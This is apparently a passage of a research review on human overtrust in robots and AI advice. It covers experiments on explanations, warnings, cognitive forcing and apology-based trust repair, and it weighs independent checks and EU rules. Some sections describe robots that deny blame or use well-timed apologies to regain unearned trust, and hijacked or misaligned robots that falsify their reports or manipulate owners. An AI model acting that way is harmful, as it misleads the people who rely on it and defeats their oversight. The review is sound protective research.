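
### Fuller advice about used cars

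The best evidence that detail can persuade people without making them more discerning comes from a study of on-screen advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced, with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Everyone saw the system's overall verdict. Some groups also saw an explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, or both.

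People who saw the full display followed correct advice 77.4% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those who saw only the overall verdict. But they rejected wrong advice only 35.4% of the time, compared with 43.8% for the verdict-only group. The full display made people more likely to agree with the system whether it was right or wrong.

Their overall score still rose, from 61.8% to 66.9%, because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice. Many people had been too sceptical, and across the whole experiment they rejected correct advice about twice as often as wrong advice. Someone with a reliable robot and little at stake may be better off agreeing with it more often.

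The fuller display would lower people's scores instead of raising them if they responded in the same way to a machine that was right less than 47% of the time. Even with the original system, the display would do more harm than good if following wrong advice were more than about 3.4 times as harmful as rejecting right advice. Medicine reminders could easily exceed that ratio, because following a wrong one may mean a double dose, while rejecting a correct one may mean a late dose.

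The separate verdicts were the main problem, reducing rejection of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. The effect of explanations on rejection could have been due to chance. Seeing the photographs and specifications point to different conclusions didn't change people's decisions, although the researchers had expected it to make them more careful. When the two agreed, people became more likely to accept the advice, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

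Outside the experiment, two sources that agree are often right, so people were applying a sensible rule where it didn't work. They could make the same mistake with a robot whose camera and schedule both rely on one wrong database entry.

The researchers suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability. They also cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. Showing a contradiction may therefore be more useful than giving people more reasons to agree, provided they understand what the contradiction means.

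### Seeing the robot fail

Wagner, Borenstein and Howard also want people to become familiar with a robot's failures. Ullrich and colleagues tested whether seeing a robot fail early on would make people more careful. Their 110 participants imagined being on a 28-day safari while a robot fed their cat. Beforehand, some watched a video of the robot preparing food correctly and others watched it make a mistake. Participants also read either enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews.

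On each day of the trip, participants chose between a safari and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat and call for help. They then watched a video of the jungle or the drive. In the fourth week, the robot failed three days in a row, and the 58% of participants who went on safari all three days lost the cat.

Before the trip, people who had seen the robot fail rated their trust at 3.5 out of 10, compared with 6.5 for those who had seen it succeed. After one week, the ratings were 6.8 and 7.6. The demonstration made no significant difference to how often people checked on the cat or to whether they lost it, which happened to 52% of those who had seen the failure and 64% of the others. But with about 55 people in each group, the study could have missed a fairly large benefit. The reviews affected trust less, and their effect had disappeared by the end of the first week.

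People's growing trust was based on limited evidence. They saw the feeding results only when they checked, about eight times on average in the first three weeks. A robot that failed on three days in ten would pass all eight random checks about one time in seventeen.

A fixed habit of checking every other day would have saved the cat, whatever people thought of the robot, because the cat could survive two and a half days without food. This schedule takes three or four trips a week. People averaged 3.2 trips in the first week, but only 2.3 by the third.

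These results suggest that one onboarding session won't be enough, because good experience soon outweighs an early failure. In the office fire, people saw the robot fail on the roundabout tour only minutes before the alarm, and all 13 still followed it. A demonstration may need to involve the task people will later trust the robot with, and may need to be repeated.

Ullrich and colleagues consider having machines fail harmlessly at regular intervals. For example, a coffee machine might pour too much water about every third time, so that its owner never leaves it unattended. They acknowledge that this would annoy customers and damage the maker's reputation. They think small quirks such as imperfect grammar are more realistic, but note that these might make a machine seem more human and likeable. This could increase overtrust instead of reducing it.

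### Confidence displays and timed prompts

Another approach is to warn people at the moment they rely on the machine. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had people fly a simulated drone along a road to look for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could let the drone inspect the road or check a photograph themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather but 50% once a thunderstorm began. People who checked the photographs themselves during the storm were right 86% of the time.

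An indicator on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability, but it had little effect. Participants who had only this indicator did 15% of the inspections themselves in good weather and 22% in the storm, a difference that could be due to chance. They kept using the drone even though they could see the indicator drop and hear the thunder.

Other groups also got a prompt when the system detected overtrust, which it defined by two conditions:

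the user chooses the machine, and the user's own success rate > the machine's success rate

The system waited until both conditions had held at two of the last three checkpoints. It then showed a red warning triangle, played a falling tone, displayed a drone with cartoon eyes, or showed the sentence "This choice might not be a good idea." People who saw the sentence did 63% of the inspections themselves during the storm, compared with 37% to 42% for the other prompts. Only the sentence did significantly better than no prompt.

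Accuracy in the storm was 72% with the sentence and 60% without a prompt. The differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant, but these two groups had only 28 and 29 people, and the gain is about what the extra inspections should have produced. A separate measure of how well people distinguished damaged road from sound road improved significantly. The analysis left out 78 of the 194 participants because they had steered the drone off course and run out of time, so the results may not apply to people who struggle with the controls.

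The researchers controlled the weather, so they knew when the drone was unreliable. A home robot with a wrong entry in its schedule would have no similar sign that a warning was needed, and a hijacked one could leave the warning out. The experiment also never showed a prompt when the drone was working well, so it didn't test whether false alarms would discourage people from following good advice.

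Some later systems are designed to show a cue only when it is useful, partly because constantly watching an indicator adds to people's workload. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes one that predicts how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without a confidence cue.

A system might also detect overtrust from how people behave. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted false information in a chatbot's answers and recorded what 77 people did as they solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. People who accepted the errors tended to skip the task instructions and copy large amounts of text. Some hesitated and asked a follow-up question but still accepted the false answer.

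The team sees this as a first step towards warnings that appear only when someone needs them. A home robot would have to look for different signs, such as whether its owner reads the label before taking a pill. It would also need a camera pointed at the owner, which would give a hijacker more to see.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this online with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, and what to replace it with to keep a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, but a quarter of the time it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing another.

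In the simpler designs, people immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation, sometimes with the AI's confidence as a percentage. In the other three, they had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing because they interrupt automatic acceptance.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the simpler designs and 48% of the time with the forcing designs. They chose the right ingredient on those questions 8% and 27% of the time, respectively, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. The forcing designs therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

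Overall performance was about the same in both sets of designs, so the forcing steps must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The published averages imply that people chose the correct ingredient on those questions about 72% of the time with the simpler designs and 67% with the forcing designs. With the forcing designs, people followed wrong advice 16 percentage points less often and right advice only about 5 points less often, so they did become somewhat better at telling the two apart. That trade-off would be well worth it for advice about medicines, but perhaps not for a robot's lunch suggestions.

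The three forcing designs did about equally well, and an explanation with a confidence percentage did no better than an explanation alone. Even an accurate percentage might not help much if people ignore it, as they ignored the drone's indicator. Liu and colleagues add that language models often give poor estimates of how likely they are to be right.

People found the forcing designs more complex than simpler designs, which gives makers a reason to leave them out. The forcing designs also helped more when people enjoyed effortful thinking. On the full task of choosing which ingredient to replace and what to replace it with, only those people improved significantly when the AI was wrong.

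Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations. The paper also reports no known test of forcing as a defence against manipulation in a longer conversation. Delaying one answer on a screen is easy, but a robot may give dozens of instructions a day, and few owners would wait 30 seconds for each. Makers could reserve the extra step for instructions that could do serious harm. Before a medication reminder, for instance, the robot could ask its owner when the next dose is due.

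Leaving people free to check is less reliable, because some never will. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) describes an experiment in which 199 people could look up anything they liked while using a chatbot that was wrong on half of the questions. Whether they checked its answers depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they already trusted chatbots, rather than on the answers. Some checked whatever the question, while others trusted the chatbot by default.

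### Fewer human-like features

Yazan's team also varied the chatbot's manner, and people agreed with its wrong answers more often when it was warm than when it was neutral. This supports the advice to avoid human-like features, at least for conversation. Aroyo and colleagues similarly ask designers of social robots to counteract unintended human-likeness.

The evidence from robots is weaker. In two of the medication videos, the robot greeted the user, introduced itself, recalled earlier conversations, showed empathy and gestured as it spoke. In the other two, it gave only the necessary information. Of the viewers who chose one of the two times, 62 of 84 (74%) followed the sociable robot and 51 of 82 (62%) followed the plain one. Wagner, Borenstein and Howard would expect a difference in this direction, but it could be due to chance.

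A human-like shape may matter less than a warm manner. In the experiment on robot authority, people obeyed a small humanoid for about as long as they obeyed a modified vacuum cleaner. Human-like expressions can also restore trust after an error, as they partly did in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), but this helps the user only if the robot deserves the trust. Plain words may work better than a face for warnings, since the written sentence in the drone experiment changed people's behaviour significantly more than the cartoon eyes did.

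### The cues compared

The best test for robots would have a physical robot give both right and wrong instructions, with and without an explanation, confidence display or warning. The experiments above that measured whether people followed both right and wrong advice used screens. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* notes that researchers have most often measured trust in robots with questionnaires after short and often scripted encounters, which can't show whether people have become better at rejecting wrong advice.

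In the table, each arrow points from the rate without the cue to the rate with it. For the drone, "wrong advice" means relying on the drone during the storm.

| Cue | Task | Robot or screen | Following wrong advice | Following right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation with system records | Medication time | Robot on video | Correct time unknown; all following 73% → 63%, within chance | Correct time unknown |
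| Claim to know the closest exit, compared with a bare invitation | Evacuation | Simulated robot on screen | Not tested | 22% → 44%, though the other exit was just as good |
| Explanation | Used-car prices | Screen | 60% → 62%, within chance | 70% → 75% |
| Separate verdicts from photographs and specifications | Used-car prices | Screen | 58% → 64% | 70% → 75% |
| Explanation and separate verdicts | Used-car prices | Screen | 56% → 65% | 68% → 77% |
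| Video of the robot failing, compared with a video of it succeeding | Feeding a cat | Robot on video | Cats lost: 64% → 52%, within chance | Not measured separately |
| Constant reliability display | Finding potholes | Simulated drone on screen | 78%, with no comparison group | 85%, with no comparison group |
| Written prompt on signs of overtrust | Finding potholes | Simulated drone on screen | 78% → 37% | Not tested |
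| Confidence percentage added to an explanation | Replacing ingredients | Screen | No significant difference | No significant difference in overall performance |
| Deciding first, waiting or asking to see the advice | Replacing ingredients | Screen | 64% → 48% | About 72% → 67%, calculated from averages |

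## Protections that do not depend on the robot's own word

Most of the cues in those experiments came from the robot itself. That is no great problem when a robot makes an honest mistake, because nobody has chosen its explanation to hide the fault. The explanation may even help reveal it, as the mention of a shared family account did for some viewers of the medication video. But whoever controls a robot also controls its explanations, confidence figures and apologies. A hijacker who had changed the schedule would leave out the shared account, and might suggest that the owner was getting forgetful. A misaligned robot raises the same problem without an intruder, because the model that pursues the wrong aim also writes the explanation.

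An honest robot can reduce overtrust by explaining its faults, but a hijacker has every reason to hide them. Pasquali (2022), in *Social Engineering Defense Solutions Through Human-Robot Interaction*, describes a treasure hunt in which the robot iCub showed four staged mechanical faults. Players began to rely less on its hints only if they noticed all four faults or the robot explained them.

Some attackers control only part of what a robot reports. For example, a relative with the app password might be able to change the medication schedule but not the record of who changed it. In that case, asking the robot for its records would help. It might not help after a full takeover, because attackers can falsify a robot's reports about itself, as Shen, Geng and colleagues showed in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026).

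Research on trust repair, meaning what a robot says or does to win back trust after an error, gives some idea of how much an attacker could achieve with words alone. These studies are evidence about overtrust, because the robots made staged mistakes and had not been hijacked, but a hijacker could make a robot say the same things.

### Apologies in a simulated fire

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, had 319 people follow a robot to a meeting room in a simulated office. A fire alarm then sounded, and they had 30 seconds to get out. The robot offered to guide them, and 71% followed it if it had earlier gone straight to the meeting room, compared with 24% if it had taken a detour through another room.

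Some of the robots that had taken the detour apologised for it or promised to do better. When they did this on arriving at the meeting room, 40% of people later followed them, and neither message made a statistically significant difference. When they did it during the emergency, 79% followed. An empty speech bubble had no significant effect, so the messages didn't work just by attracting attention.

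People therefore became willing to follow the robot again, although it had only talked between the detour and the decision and had not become more reliable. The claim "This exit is closer" also persuaded participants to follow it without checking, although the marked exit was about as close.

In *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, Nayyar and Wagner (2018) repeated the comparison and got much the same result. The robot persuaded 23% of people with an early message and 70% with a late one. When the late message stayed on screen for only three seconds, it persuaded 53%, which suggests that people needed time to take it in. Without an emergency, the timing made no clear difference. The researchers suspected that people in a hurry notice only a few cues and so give a lot of weight to whatever the robot has just told them.

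Both studies probably overstate the effect, because the researchers left out people who couldn't identify the robot's message afterwards. That removed 29% of participants from the first study and 234 of 523 from the second. Someone who missed an apology is unlikely to have forgiven the robot because of it. In the physical office fire, all 13 people who had been on the roundabout tour followed the robot without an apology, so an attacker might not need one.

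Robinette and colleagues advised that a robot should wait to address its mistake until the next time someone has to decide whether to trust it. This advice is as useful to a hijacker, who can choose when the robot addresses its mistake, as it is to the designer of a reliable robot.

### Excuses from a delivery robot

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, varied what robots said after a failure while keeping their success rate at 75%. In the online task, set in an imaginary hospital, participants chose 60 times whether to let a robot deliver medicine or steer it themselves.

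The researchers used people's choices to estimate whether their trust was high or low before each delivery and how likely it was to change afterwards.

| What happened | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, then a denial | 88% | 0% |
| Failure, then a short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, then a long explanation | 74% | 10% |
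| Failure, then an apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

When trust was high, robots preserved it best by denying responsibility for a failure. Once trust was low, a failure with a long explanation restored about half as much trust as a successful delivery. In one such explanation, the robot said staff had cleaned its smudged camera, "so this won't happen again". The success rate across the fleet stayed the same, and each delivery used a robot with a different name, so people could not see whether a particular robot kept its word.

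This trust lowered people's expected scores. A successful robot delivery earned 50 points and a failed one lost 100, while steering by hand always earned 30. At a 75% success rate, relying on the robot earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, less than half as much as steering. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to break even. Steering took more effort, but someone who cared only about the score should always have steered by hand. People let the robot deliver alone in about half of deliveries even when their estimated trust was low, and in more than 90% when it was high.

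The ranking of the messages is tentative because Mangalindan and colleagues analysed data from only 16 people, who can't have seen many more than 240 failures in total, split among four kinds of message. The robots always gave some justification after a failure, so the experiment can't show whether any message worked better than silence. The researchers advise against denials that shift blame from a robot that is at fault, but that advice wouldn't stop an attacker from using them.

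### A sad face and a second chance

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* used a physical robot with four legs, an arm and a small screen for a face. The robot fetched foam bricks for 30 students and, in a separate task, counted how many were left. After each failure it showed a sad face, apologised and asked for another chance. The students rated their trust from 0 to 100.

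| Task | After success | After failure | After the apology | Share of the lost trust recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

The students gave the later ratings before the robot had another try, so here too trust rose without any gain in reliability. Most of the recovery was in how friendly and communicative the robot seemed to them. Their belief in its competence recovered only partly, so they hadn't simply forgotten the mistake. Even so, 90% would have given it a similar task after one failure, and 63% after two. No student saw the robot fail without apologising, so some of the recovery may have come from a few minutes passing rather than from the apology.

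Other evidence is less favourable to apologies. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes Connor Esterwood's meta-analysis of 22 studies, which found that regaining trust is hard and that apologies don't always work. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports an experiment in which no strategy fully restored people's belief in a robot's ability or integrity after three violations. Excuses will probably stop working for a hijacker who keeps giving obviously bad instructions, but a hijacker who needs only one bank transfer may not have to restore trust fully.

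The effect of an apology also depends on what people think caused the error. *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites research in which an apology helped when people blamed a robot's error on incompetence. Robinette and colleagues cite an investment game between people, in which players forgave an honest mistake after a promise to do better but did not forgive deliberate deception. An attacker's apology should therefore work best on someone who mistakes the attack for clumsiness. People can easily make this mistake, as did those whose text assistant was always wrong.

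### Confirmation from somewhere else

A better protection against a hijacked robot is to get the information a decision depends on from a source the robot can't alter. The woman with the pills could phone the pharmacist or use a locked dispenser that the pharmacist fills and programs. Before making a payment, her bank could show the recipient and amount on her phone and wait for her to approve it there.

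For robots, such confirmation is mostly a proposal. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* suggests that a robot should ask for human confirmation after two errors in a row, but the researchers didn't test this. Their version also lets the robot decide when to ask, which makes sense for accidental errors but not if the robot has been hijacked.

In the two-barrier calculation, the more trusting user's risk of harm was 0.95%. A separate check that stopped nine in ten bad instructions would reduce it to 0.095%, the same reduction as making the safeguards ten times better.

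A check on the robot helps only if whatever compromises the robot doesn't also compromise the check. A phone app that gets its information from the same server as the robot could display whatever an attacker on that server wanted. The makers' servers were part of the problem in the DJI and Unitree cases. Asking another AI assistant is no better if it runs on the same misaligned model.

A second person may also fail to provide an independent check. At Harvard, groups let the undisguised robot into the dormitory much more often than individuals did, so having company didn't make people more careful. A daughter who gets a message from the robot saying that her father has taken the right pill is still relying on the robot. To check for herself, she would need to speak to him and have him read out the label, or look at a dispenser that counts pills independently of the robot.

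Of these protections, door controls have come closest to a real test, and the results are discouraging. The dormitories had card readers, and the staff in Ghent had badges and strict orders, so the robot already had no control over the check on who could enter. People defeated the check by holding the door. A turnstile, or a guard who admits each visitor, would take the decision away from passersby. Either would also need a way to let in deliveries, or someone will prop a side door open.

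### Switches, lights and records

A shutter over the camera and a switch that physically disconnects the microphone both work whatever the robot's software is doing. A recording light is reliable if it is wired to the camera's power supply so that the camera can't run without it. If software turns the light on, a hijacker can leave it off. These protections matter because of flaws like the one in the Enabot home robot, which would have let an attacker film a family without any sign.

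A button that cuts power to the motors doesn't depend on the robot's software, while a stop command in an app does. An attacker who can lock out the operator, as the flaw in the Vision 60 would allow, could presumably make the robot ignore that command. Cutting power to a humanoid may make it fall on somebody, because its legs stop balancing it. A stop button also doesn't protect against bad advice, because an owner who believes the robot has no reason to press it.

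Emergency stops are common on industrial machines, but none of the trust experiments tested whether people at home would notice a warning light or reach a button in time. Viewers' surprise at a robot's 360-degree camera showed that many people don't know what to look for.

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* makes another untested proposal, recommending photographs and time-stamped logs that let workers verify what a robot reports. These would help with mistakes, but if the robot is hijacked, the useful records are those that a door lock, bank or pill dispenser keeps by itself, because the attacker would have to break into that system too to alter them.

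Such records could also expose misuse by someone with a valid login. If a relative rescheduled an old man's doses to keep him drowsy, his doctor might see the change in the dispenser's log. But records help only after the misuse has happened, and only if someone reads them.

### Rules about what a robot may ask

A household or employer could decide in advance that its robot never has a good reason to ask for certain things, such as a password, a bank transfer, a change in medication dose or an open door. Any such request would then be a warning sign, and the owner wouldn't have to judge whether the robot is honest. Banks use the same idea when they tell customers that they will never ask for a PIN.

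A hijacker can delete a rule that exists only in the robot's software. But a rule still applies after a hijacking if people know it, or if the bank enforces it by refusing any payment that the robot starts.

No experiment has tested such a rule with people who live with a robot. The Hertfordshire guests were more reluctant when they couldn't undo what the robot asked for, so people pay some attention to the request itself. But the Ghent staff already had a rule against letting anyone in, and they broke it for a robot carrying a pizza box. A rule probably has to cover the excuse as well as the request, for instance by requiring deliveries to stay outside.

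Many risky requests also look ordinary, like the small talk about pets and birthplaces in the treasure hunt. A rule against discussing such things would make a robot a worse companion, and it would be easier for online services to stop using these details to reset passwords.

Training has a mixed record. Many Harvard students let the robot in despite a recent email about intruders. Pasquali cites research suggesting that warnings and reminders no longer work well against social engineering. Knowing the subject did help people in the tampered-chatbot study, so it may be more useful to teach patients what each pill looks like than to tell them to beware of hackers.

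Practice attacks might also help. People in the simulated email study caught a larger share of attacks when attacks were more common, so an occasional harmless fake request could keep a robot's owner alert. Nobody seems to have tried this with home robots, and owners who can't tell which requests are fake might start ignoring real ones.

### A robot that argued with people

Robots could also warn people about social engineering. Pasquali tested part of this idea with Furhat, a talking robot head, in a science-fiction text adventure. Twenty-seven people had played by the time of the thesis, 19 of them over a video link. The robot read the story aloud, and characters in the story tried tricks on the players. In one scene, the trick was to get players to walk backwards through the streets because everybody else did.

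After each such decision, the robot argued for whichever option the player had not chosen. With some players it appealed to their relationship, telling them not to make it worry. With others it gave reasons. For example, it pointed out to players who wanted to walk forwards that everyone was walking backwards, and told those who wanted to walk backwards that this was bizarre. Players then decided again.

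People on the video link at first accepted 32.4% of the manipulative proposals. After hearing the robot, they reversed 64.5% of their acceptances but also 47.4% of their refusals. Because they had refused about two thirds of the proposals, the robot's interventions did more harm than good overall. The published averages imply that acceptance rose to roughly 44%.

As a rough estimate from the same figures, acceptance would have dropped to about 12% if the robot had spoken only to players who were about to fall for a trick, and risen to about 64% if a hijacker had made it speak only to players who had refused. This assumes that the robot would have been equally persuasive in either role, and some players might have changed their minds just because the game asked them twice. The sample was also small, and the dangers were fictional.

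People who use a robot bodyguard to protect them from another robot still have to trust a robot. The bodyguard could be worth having if it came from a different maker and ran on a different model, because an attacker would have to compromise both machines. It would be much less useful if it shared a server with the robot it was guarding against.

Pasquali's larger plan was for robots to monitor people's pupils, heart rate and other involuntary signals for signs that someone was manipulating them. Expert social engineers already watch such signals to adapt their approach. If such a robot were hijacked, it could do the same, using the signals to tell when its owner was wavering.

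### European law and safety standards

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses overtrust directly by requiring the makers of high-risk AI systems to enable the people overseeing them to remain aware of automation bias, to override the system's output and to stop it with a button or a similar procedure. A means of stopping the system is a more concrete protection than awareness, because knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. These requirements apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so they don't cover every household robot.

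The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, set many of its high-risk rules to start in August 2026 and those for AI in certain regulated products to start in August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, deals more directly with hijacking. Its section "Protection against corruption" requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate interventions in that software. This should make it easier to detect tampering afterwards, provided the attacker couldn't alter the evidence too.

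Safety standards focus on physical injury. ISO 13482, the international standard for personal care robots, was first published in 2014 and mainly covers hazards such as collisions. ISO has since begun work on a standard for robots that must actively balance to stay upright, which would include walking humanoids. Home robots need rules about falls and collisions, but a robot could meet them all and still persuade someone to take the wrong pill.

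### The cost of checking

Outside checks take time, and people learn to click through them. Suppose a robot carries out 40 requests a day and each confirmation takes 15 seconds. Its owner would spend ten minutes a day confirming requests, and would probably turn the feature off within a week. Limiting confirmation to medicines, payments and doors might cut this to four prompts, or one minute, a day.

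Even that could make the owner less attentive. If someone hijacked the robot once in ten years, the owner would see about 14,600 genuine prompts for every false one. People in the email study missed more attacks even when one message in a hundred was dangerous. Pasquali notes that formal warnings lose their effect as people get used to them. If the owner read only one prompt in five, a check that should stop 90% of bad instructions would stop 18%. The trusting user's risk would then fall only from 0.95% to about 0.78%.

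This is a good argument against asking people to press "yes" all day, but a weaker one against checks that don't need their attention. A dispenser that releases one dose at a time and a daily limit on payments both work as well on the thousandth day as on the first. Where a person has to decide, the prompt could require information they must look up, such as the dose printed on the label. The forcing designs in the meal experiment suggest that such interruptions can help, though people found those designs more complex.

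Automatic limits also block legitimate exceptions. A doctor may change a dose on a Friday evening, or a burst pipe may require a payment above the limit. Somebody has to be able to override the limits, and an attacker will then try to persuade that person.

In a fire, people may have no time for these checks. An alarm system separate from the robot could light up the safe exits, but people might not notice them. In the Georgia Tech experiment, only a third of participants noticed the doorway they had come in by. It is therefore more important for evacuation robots than for most others that the makers and the building's owner secure them beforehand.

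People who live alone may have nobody to ask about a robot's advice, and they are among those most likely to need a robot's help. At bedtime, when the pharmacy is closed, a medication dispenser that the robot can't open may be their only independent check on what it tells them to take.
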